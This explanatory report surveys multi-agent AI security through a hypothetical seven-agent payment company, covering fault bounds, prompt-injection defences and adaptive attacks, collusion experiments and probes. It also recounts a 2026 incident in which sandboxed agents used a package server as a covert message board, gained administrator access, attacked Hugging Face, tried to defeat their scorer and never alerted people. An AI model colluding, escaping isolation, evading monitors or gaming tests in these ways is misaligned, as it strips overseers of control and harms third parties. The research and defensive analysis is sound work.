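Adding agents would not help if β stayed the same, because the first round would still convince 37% of the other agents on average, while the 3f + 1 requirement allows fewer than a third of the whole group to be Byzantine. For the claim to die out in a group of seven, β would have to be below δ/6, or about 0.004, which means an agent could believe no more than about one false message in 240. These figures come from a few frameworks and one kind of claim, so agents that check invoices against a reliable database might do much better.

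### A fixed bound and a growing number of bad agents

The bound f has to cover every agent that becomes Byzantine by the end of the run, so a designer who expects compromise to spread has to predict the final number. That number depends on how long the agents talk and how persuasive the attacker's text is. A group may be within its bound in the first round and exceed it in the third, and the protocol does not alert the agents that remain honest.

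Misled agents that still follow the protocol count towards f only under the wider definition of "Byzantine", which includes agents that give wrong answers. The company loses its money under either definition.

The company can reduce the spread by restricting what agents read from one another. If each agent examines the invoice alone and sends only a signed "approve" or "refuse", an attacker's argument has no obvious way to pass from one agent to another through the votes. But the agents also can't point out details that others missed.

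Compromise can also persist between runs. Chu cites an attack that inserted hostile entries into an agent's long-term memory with 98.2% success. If the payment agents share such a memory, several of them may already be misled when the next invoice arrives, even if that invoice's text is harmless.

Correcting an error later leaves more contaminated work to undo. In one framework, Xie and colleagues found that correcting the error at the second step left an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth step.

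### What the filter achieves and costs

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages. Plain claims rarely reached the final result, but claims worded to conceal their purpose reached it in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth.

Their filter breaks each message into separate claims and blocks those that contradict confirmed facts. Its three modes differ in how they handle claims it can neither confirm nor refute. The fast mode passes them on with a warning, the balanced mode checks them only if they come from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all. The table gives averages over three frameworks. Costs are per safe run, meaning a run that produced a usable result without the false claim.

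| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, fast mode | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

Performance was weaker in some cases than the averages suggest. In one framework, the fast mode kept only 58.3% of results free of one type of disguised claim, and all three modes kept 76.7% free of another type.

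Detection did little without blocking. When Xie and colleagues removed the blocking step from the strict mode, only 3.1% of results were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Two existing defences kept the claim out of 79% and 76% of results, but only 11% and 16% of runs were safe, because the defences often prevented the agents from finishing their work.

Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base used for the strict mode's checks themselves. Even if the defence succeeds 94% of the time, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers also excluded attackers who adapt to the filter.

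### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much such an exclusion can matter in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules, and prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

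| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Special wording in the model's instructions | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors that screen text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden tests unknown to the attacker | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

Standard attacks from a fixed collection had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences based on special wording. A defence that trained the model on known attacks had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the adaptive attack raised to 96%. Testing with a fixed collection therefore gave almost no indication of how these defences would perform against an attacker who had studied them.

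One defence runs the model a second time with a hidden harmless request and compares the two runs. Keeping the design secret helped somewhat, as the automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76% of the time with none.

The automated attack search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with a large crowd, so it does not mean that a typical person would beat the program.

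These success rates measure whether an attacker can eventually find a text that works, not how often a single message works. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and did not measure the cost of each attack, so their results do not give a value for S, the cost of finding a text that fools one agent. They argue that a defence that a group of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure in the way that good cryptography is.

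They also tested the defences on individual models rather than on a group of agents that vote. If all seven payment agents use the same model and detector, the attacker can probably reuse one successful text on all of them. If the agents had different defences, the attacker would have to find one text that works against at least three of them, or several texts. But stacking more detectors did not stop the attacks in these tests.

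The experiments on agreement described earlier mostly used attackers who did not adapt to the defence, so the success rates reported for those defences may also be overstated.

### Defences that limit what an agent can do

None of those twelve defences strictly limits what a model can do once hostile text has fooled it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this by separating instructions from data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which combines CaMeL with formal rules about the order of events, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe how it works:

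1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes the steps as a short program.
2. A second model reads untrusted material, such as an invoice, and extracts values from it. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter applies a policy that allows or denies the call, depending on its arguments and their labels.

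Text hidden in an invoice can change a value that the second model extracts, but it cannot give instructions to the planning model. Suppose the hidden text replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's. If the policy allows payments only to account numbers from the supplier database, the interpreter blocks the payment, even if the text has completely fooled the second model. Knowing the policy doesn't help the attacker unless the policy or the interpreter has a flaw.

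*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts the system resources a program can use. If a sandbox permits email, an attacker's text can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL's interpreter can block that message because the data carries a label showing who may read it.

The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of what the second model extracts. If the model reads a false invoice from a supplier already in the database and reports that it is genuine, the interpreter can trace the verdict to the invoice but cannot detect that the verdict is wrong. Seven agents built this way could all approve the invoice. The company would still need a vote to catch such errors, and the vote would work best if the agents' errors were independent.

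The policy can also be too narrow. CaMeL's policy receives one tool call at a time, so the hundred small false invoices in the earlier example would pass unless the policy also tracked their total.

CaMeL has to trust the user's request, the planning model, the interpreter, the labels, the policies and any database the policies rely on. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the interpreter for using a restricted form of Python, in which variables can change type while a program runs and errors can change the order of steps. A language designed for security would make the plans easier to check in advance.

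All seven agents would probably share one interpreter and one set of policies, so a single flaw could affect all of them, just as it could if all seven ran on one model. But people can inspect and test a small piece of ordinary software much more thoroughly than a language model.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with "comparable task performance". But some tasks must become harder, because CaMeL's planning model has to choose the steps without seeing untrusted data. It cannot make a detailed plan for a request such as "do whatever the supplier's email asks". An agent without CaMeL could carry out that request, but it would also follow any instructions an attacker wrote in the email.

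### What an attack costs

An attacker may also bypass the agents' reasoning by breaking into the computers they run on. The attacker could then read the agents' signing keys or change the software that counts their votes. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models can carry out such break-ins in simulated company networks.

In April 2026, a model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. According to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines, and the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the expert would cost $2,000.

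By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much harder network, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

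The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what a user of the public version could do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models some access they should not have had. A real intruder might need more attempts, or might trigger an alarm and lose access.

Even so, by December 2026 it was unsafe to assume that an attacker with a budget of $200 and an unrestricted model of this kind could not break into a hardened company network that nobody was monitoring. A threat model from early that year could have assumed that nobody could break into a hardened company network on that budget.

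Safeguards on the strongest models may delay attackers by only a few months. The institute's earlier comparison found that the best open models, whose users can often remove the safeguards, trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. However, the institute cautions that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the large advances of spring 2026.

Open models were also cheaper. An attempt that used 100 million tokens on the smaller simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model that got about as far. The same number of tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. A threat model that states an attacker's budget needs to include the date and the AI model used, because the same sum may buy a much stronger attack a few months later.

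The payment company's exposure depends on the number of separate networks as well as the price of each attack. If all seven agents run on one network, a single $168 break-in may compromise all of them. If each agent runs on its own network, and all the networks are equally hard to enter, reaching three agents costs about $504, still far less than one false invoice for $4,900.

Separate networks offer more protection if somebody monitors them. Suppose each break-in has a 30% chance of detection, independently of the others, and the company stops all payments when it detects one. An attacker who must break into one network escapes detection 70% of the time, but one who must break into three escapes only 34% of the time. But if all the networks use the same monitoring software, a method that evades it on one network may work on the others.

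## Experiments on collusion and its detection

An attacker does not need to compromise agents that already work together against their owner's interests. Researchers have put language-model agents in simulated markets, without telling them to collude, and measured whether prices rose. In other experiments, researchers told agents to collude and tested whether a monitor could distinguish them from honest agents.

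### Restricting output without instructions

Collusion is tacit when firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls it "autonomous algorithmic collusion" when algorithms keep prices high though nobody designed them to collude. Researchers often test for it with the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026) uses a version in which the price falls linearly as total output rises.

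Suppose two suppliers' agents sell the same product. The price is $130 minus $1 for every unit the two suppliers produce in total, and each unit costs $10 to make.

| Situation | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 40 each | $50 | $1,600 each |
| Both restrict output | 30 each | $70 | $1,800 each |
| One breaks ranks | 45 and 30 | $55 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

Both agents earn more if they restrict output, but either could earn even more for one round by raising its own output. They therefore tend to keep output low only if they expect retaliation.

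Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, ran a similar game, mainly with GPT-4, now an old model. Each agent chose its output and how much to invest in lowering its costs. It saw its own past decisions, the total output, and the resulting prices and profits, but not the formula behind them. Two such agents playing each other without communicating produced less than at the Nash equilibrium. The price sometimes reached 200% of the Nash price according to the body of the paper, but 200% above it according to the abstract, which would be three times the Nash price.

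Low output could also be a mistake. To check this, Deshpande and Jacobson paired the model with a firm that always chose the Nash output and with one that always made the most profitable reply to recent results. Prices stayed competitive in both cases, so the model seems able to compete when its opponent does. In markets with several firms, requiring only the few largest to make the most profitable reply returned prices to the Nash level.

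Agents can also collude when they set prices directly. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that a model with only seven billion parameters was enough to produce tacit collusion over 300 rounds, although the agents started out believing that prices should be near the competitive level. It reports similar behaviour in larger models.

Prompt wording can affect agents' pricing even when nobody tells them to collude. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), small changes in wording moved GPT-4 agents' prices up or down in an earlier experiment. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had another language model repeatedly rewrite the strategic advice given to agents in two-firm markets. The agents found stable ways to collude, which also worked in markets they had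 not seen. A company that automatically tunes its prompts for profit might therefore get collusion that nobody asked for. However, both firms in Tian's experiment received the same advice, which real competitors normally would not.

### The number and mix of agents

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured how far prices rose above the Nash level in different groups. A "patient" agent gives more weight to future profits than a "myopic" one.

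| Agents in the market | Price above the Nash level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents, on a 32-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model | 21% |

The effect nearly disappeared with five sellers. Coordination also broke down when a language-model agent faced a conventional learning algorithm, which could not interpret the agent's attempts to cooperate on price.

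Using a different language model for each agent may do little to reduce collusion. The pair with models of different sizes raised prices almost as much as the matched pair, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also suggests that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion. Differences in patience or information seem to matter more than differences in the model, but these results come from a few simulated markets. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that such studies are often limited to two agents with fixed rules of interaction.

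The suppliers' agents are probably the more immediate concern for the payment company. If only two of them bid for an order, the company could pay too much even if its own seven agents check every invoice correctly.

### Anthropic's experiments with competing and cooperating agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

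Anthropic does not report the number of runs or how far prices rose, so the result is hard to compare with the 3% increase among five sellers. Matching prices alone are also weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would end up at the same price if they competed fiercely, though that price would be close to cost. The explicit agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence.

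In another experiment, three agents running on the same Claude model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, agents on every model tested came to assume the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and ran disguised programs that shut down competing work. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

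Agents can agree to a truce that their users don't want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest, and the losers abandoned the conversions their users had requested. In other runs, agents asked a person to step in, which is safer because it leaves the decision to someone with authority over it.

Agents on the same model also made similar choices. In an experiment on building a game, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. This supports the earlier argument that such agents could coordinate by choosing what they all find obvious. But similar choices can also hurt the group. In a prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents defected at the same time. In one run of a test with a shared job queue, agents submitted 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

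Communication may make agents more useful as well as more dangerous. In a search for software vulnerabilities, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. However, about half of the 266 were in code the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code assigned to the separate agents, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The experiment therefore does not show how much less useful the agents would be if they could not communicate.

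Honest agents can discuss a decision and still overlook a fact that only one of them knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents shared facts that favoured the wrong option and private facts that favoured the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. In the payment company, six agents might approve an invoice because it looks routine, while the seventh knows that the supplier's account number has just changed but doesn't press the point.

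### Agents with instructions to collude

In *TAMAS*, the attacker writes hostile instructions for the colluding agents, so the benchmark tests whether collusion works, not whether it arises unprompted. Its six attack types are hostile text in the user's request, false claims of authority, hostile text in material the agents read, a Byzantine agent, colluding agents, and agents that contradict each other. It has ten cases of each attack in each of five fields, including finance and healthcare, or 300 in total. It also includes 100 harmless tasks and a score that combines safety with success on ordinary work, so a system cannot score well by refusing everything.

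*TAMAS* covers ten models and several ways of organising the agents, and concludes that multi-agent systems are highly vulnerable. However, comparing its collusion and Byzantine attacks does not isolate the effect of coordination, because the Byzantine attack uses one disruptive agent, while the collusion attack can use several agents that pursue a specific goal. A fairer comparison would give the same goal to the same number of agents and vary only whether they could coordinate.

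Small differences in success rate are also unreliable with 50 cases per attack. Even if an attack failed in all 50 cases against one system, its true success rate on similar cases could be nearly 6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

Agents told to collude do not always do so. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, they told some agents to secretly steer the vote towards the worse option. All the instructed agents voted for that option in only 41% of runs. The figure was 43% when the instructed agents had no private channel and were told to act alone, so the channel did not make them more likely to vote as instructed.

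In another test, agents received the same instruction with a note that they could decide whether to go along. Of 2,362 agents, 76% agreed in private or voted for the worse option, including 29% that did both. A company's estimate of its agents' willingness to collude could therefore vary widely depending on whether it counts private agreement, votes or both.

### Detectors that read activations

A monitor may be able to detect collusion by using a probe, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in an agent's activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which planned in a private channel how to steer the vote. The probe scores each agent, and the monitor combines the scores into one for the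 group. One method uses the highest score, while another compares the two highest with the two lowest.

They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the AUROC of the best of five methods. The first three rows cover four open models, and the last covers one.

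| Test | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Committees like those used in training | 1.00 on every model |
| Blackjack, with signals hidden in table talk | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Six other kinds of task, such as code review and news writing | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Agents that approved each other's work without instructions to collude | 0.73 |

The blackjack result is impressive because the probes had not been trained on this kind of collusion. One agent counted cards and hid the count in ordinary conversation so that its partner knew how much to bet. A monitor running on Claude Sonnet was given examples of the probes' training data and then read the conversation. It caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

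The best method differed from model to model, though, and a defender has to choose one in advance. On GPT-OSS-20B, one method reached 0.99 in the blackjack test, while the other four scored between 0.40 and 0.77. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the best score on the six other kinds of task was 0.64, compared with 0.88 for the same model with two colluders among four.

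Uninstructed collusion was even harder to detect. Two agents had to judge each other's work, but a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it to do so properly. They sometimes approved it anyway, and Rose and colleagues counted this as collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that some of these approvals may have been bad judgement, in which case there was no collusion for the probes to detect.

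### False alarms

A detection method with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. On the six other kinds of task, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups when Rose and colleagues allowed 1% of honest groups to trigger a false alarm. If ten of the payment company's 10,000 invoices involved collusion, a monitor with these rates would catch about four of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so investigators would have to check about 26 alarms, on average, to find one real case.

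Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate also takes many honest examples, and the blackjack test had only 20. A detector that raises no false alarms in 20 honest games could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. Mohsin and Rahman's estimates are more reliable because they used 1,900 runs without collusion, so a 1% rate corresponds to 19 false alarms.

They also found that a detector's threshold did not carry over well between tasks. Moving a threshold from committee votes to code review raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.5%, and moving one in the other direction raised it to 4%. The company would need to set the threshold again on its own honest traffic, but this requires no examples of collusion.

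### Detecting an instruction or a decision

All the colluders in the probes' training data had received an instruction to collude, and none of the honest agents had. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instruction, without detecting whether an agent intended to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained like those of Rose and colleagues could not distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published design, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

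Detection performance also depends on whether it is measured before or after the vote. A rule that checked whether anyone had voted for the worse option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but before the vote it had no votes to check. The table shows how many attempts each detector caught before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Probe trained only on colluders and honest agents | 6% |
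| Best language model reading the public discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely | 45% |

The probe that reached 86% also relied mostly on the instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' input, its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The AUROC of the probe trained on free choices fell only to 0.73, so activations do contain some information about an agent's decision. That probe is still a weak monitor, and more training examples did not improve it.

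A detector of instructions to collude can be useful when the company cannot see the instructions itself. If a false invoice contains hidden text telling the agents to work together, the company benefits from an alarm even if every agent ignored the text. But the alarm alone is not a reason to dismiss the flagged agent as dishonest.

Probes may also detect a harmful goal that came from training. Mohsin and Rahman trained a model on colluders' replies and then gave it only honest instructions. The probe separated agents using this model from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but with its earlier threshold unchanged, it raised false alarms in 21% to 28% of honest runs. The probe may also have detected some other trace of the training replies, such as their style.

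Text monitors cannot detect collusion that leaves no evidence in the text. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. These silent attempts usually failed, and made up only 19% of the successful ones. Reading an agent's written reasoning does not fully solve the problem. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study in which the most collusive model openly stated its intention to cooperate, but its written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it made its decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

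### Detection across different owners

Companies that own different agents normally cannot inspect one another's models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) considers a procurement platform where competing suppliers' agents secretly agree on who wins each round. Every bid looks reasonable, and the agents may need only a pattern of wording or timing to communicate the agreement. The platform can observe at most the agents' messages, their tool calls and the timing of both.

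The proposed detector looks for statistical links between agents' behaviour and the outcomes. It checks, for instance, whether the results depend on which agent sent which message more than chance would explain. The paper's performance figures are placeholders for experiments still to come, so they say nothing about how well the detector works. Its mathematical limit does not depend on them:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

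ε measures how much the colluders' visible behaviour differs statistically from innocent behaviour. If ε is 0.005 and the company accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector that relies on this behaviour can catch more than 6% of collusion cases. If the company sees only a random half of the colluders' messages, and each message contributes equally and independently to ε, the limit falls to about 4.5%.

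A longer exchange can help the defender as well as the colluders. If ε is 0.005 for each message and the messages are independent, it adds up to 0.5 over 100 messages, which raises the limit to 51%. But the monitor has to connect those messages. Colluders can spread their signals over several sessions, and a monitor that starts afresh each time will never accumulate the evidence. Ghanem suggests linking sessions through stable agent identities, which requires protection against attackers who keep registering new ones.

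The limit also applies only to passive monitoring. A platform could intervene by delaying messages at random or requiring bids in a fixed format, which would leave less room for hidden signals, much like the measures for reducing leakage discussed earlier. Agents can also collude through readable, truthful messages that contain no hidden code.

### What happens when access is lost

| Detector | Access it needs | What remains without that access |
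|---|---|---|
| Probes of Rose and colleagues and Mohsin and Rahman | Activations of every agent | Public messages, and private ones if the company records them |
| SentinelNet | Complete transcripts | Only the visible part of the debate |
| Detector proposed by Ghanem | At least some messages, tool calls and timing data | A lower limit on detection as more data are missing |

A company that runs all seven payment agents on open models can read their activations. If it rents a closed model instead, only the provider can read them. If the agents belong to seven different companies, probably nobody can read the activations of all seven.

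Even complete records may not help if the monitor examines each agent separately. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues in which attackers split an attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

### Why a detection rate is not a guarantee

A detection rate applies only to the kinds of collusion tested, while a fault bound covers anything that the permitted number of Byzantine agents might do. A monitor that caught 86% of attempts in one set of committees therefore provides no comparable protection against a new scheme.

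Colluders who know about the monitor can also lower the detection rate. In one version of Mohsin and Rahman's test, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers told all the agents about the monitor, and to 55% when they also told colluders to evade it. Resetting the monitor's threshold recovered much of the loss. These colluders had only been told to evade the monitor, and agents trained to evade it might succeed more often.

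Repeated attempts increase the risk. Even if the detection rate stays at 86%, there is about a 53% chance that at least one of five independent attempts will escape detection. The company cannot calculate the risk for a form of collusion that nobody has tested.

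## Incidents in which isolated agents worked together

In most of those experiments, researchers gave the agents a channel or a market in which they could collude. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate worked together anyway. Each had its own task and its own sandbox, a closed computing environment without direct internet access. About 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

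These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

### A message board on a package server

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Agents often need to install software for such tasks, so OpenAI gave them an internal package server that supplied copies, to keep them from downloading it directly from the internet. The server was part of the isolation, but agents in separate sandboxes shared it and could leave text on it for others to find.

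| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file. Others discover such notes and begin exchanging requests. |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using this message board and notices internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run that uses the server as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
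| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents makes the server unavailable. OpenAI discovers that agents have gained administrator access, and rebuilds the server. |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents start new message boards. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. |

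### Separate sandboxes with a shared server

OpenAI designed its controls to address unauthorised outgoing traffic, connections to prohibited destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. It does not list communication between agents among these risks. The design assumed that running agents in different sandboxes kept them separate.

In May, the agents also shared a credential for the server, which let them read and write notes without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but the main message board agents used in July worked without it. Agents put their messages in folder names, which required no more permission than installing a package. Removing the credential therefore did not isolate agents that still shared the server.

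Folder names are a covert channel even in Lampson's narrow sense, since nobody intended them to carry messages. This channel had a large capacity, as agents split files into pieces and stored each piece as a folder name. More than a million of the board's 1.2 million entries were such pieces. A limit of a few bits per message would not have indicated how much the group could share.

The seven payment agents might have a similar connection. Suppose each runs in its own sandbox, but all of them can read and edit the supplier database. One agent could then write in a supplier's "notes" field that the human reviewer is away, and the other six could read it. To check that the agents are isolated, the company would have to find everything that one agent can change and another can observe, including services it installed for security.

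Agents that share a model may need few words to understand each other once they can communicate. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Two agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

The agents may also have learned to look for one another. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels. In one training run for the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

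### Messages that wait to be read

Agents can work together without running at the same time. A note can stay on a server for hours or weeks before another agent reads it, so a delay that would make an honest group miss its deadline may hinder colluders very little.

The agent that started the main July board had a limited budget. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the first passed on its notes. This handover let the project continue beyond the limit on how long each agent could run. The successor organised hundreds of agents, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

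The program that scored the test ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so an agent working alone could not learn from watching it. Several agents left behind scripts that reported the scorer's activity to the board. One script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did not need to be running, or to know who would come next. A threat model that includes only the agents active at one moment would not cover this kind of cooperation.

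Deleting the messages is not a complete remedy either, because it does not remove what a model has already learned. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the rebuild in early July had erased the old board. But the main model in the attack had been trained while agents were using that board, and agents running on that model soon created another.

### An attacker with the resources of a group

Threat models often describe what one compromised agent knows and how many attempts it can make, but on the message board, each agent's discoveries became available to all the others. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. The next day, it found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others turned to the attack.

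Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly. In the earlier cost formula, the search counts once for the whole group, and each further agent that uses the result adds only a little. More searches also make at least one success more likely, as repeated attempts by one attacker do, and here the whole group could use a single success.

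A fault bound would not have helped, even though the 1,200 agents on the board were well under a third of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The agents were not voting on anything, so the honest majority had no way to overrule an attack on another company. Likewise, the payment company's bound of two protects the vote on an invoice but not a bank password that any one agent can find and pass on.

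The agents also shared their mistakes with one another. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the programs, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received perfect scores. Much of their work, including the attack on Hugging Face, aimed to learn about or defeat this nonexistent check.

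Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They add that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The colluders also had trouble with identities and timing. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Nineteen agents then published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and took their silence as consent. A defender might be able to exploit these weaknesses by posting false messages, at least until the agents start checking signatures.

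### Agents that risked their own task

Some agents on the board ran experiments that could make them fail their own task and mainly benefited others, unlike the rational participants in the model by Aiyer and colleagues. For example, agents hoped that a crashed target program would restart as an easier version they had prepared. To test this, an agent had to crash its own target, with almost no chance of recovering it if the experiment failed.

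Other agents recruited volunteers who had little budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agreed to end its run for an experiment although it still had a very large budget.

These decisions were partly self-interested. Many volunteers had already seen a calculated flag and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. The agent with the large budget reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". Wijk and colleagues had a language model analyse 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and only 21 wanted to help peers or the group.

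Penalties do little to deter an agent that thinks it has nothing left to lose. Suppose the payment company replaces any agent that approves a false invoice. An agent that expects to be replaced anyway has no self-interested reason to refuse, and may approve the invoice to help another agent.

One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it complied. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it. The payment company should therefore not assume that an agent that declines to join a conspiracy will report it.

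### Alerts and records

A monitor protects a system only if somebody acts on what it detects. The alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, but the run continued. OpenAI says that when it repaired the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or its significance.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a system that stops a test automatically when nobody responds. Stopping is the safer default, as it is with unanswered payment requests.

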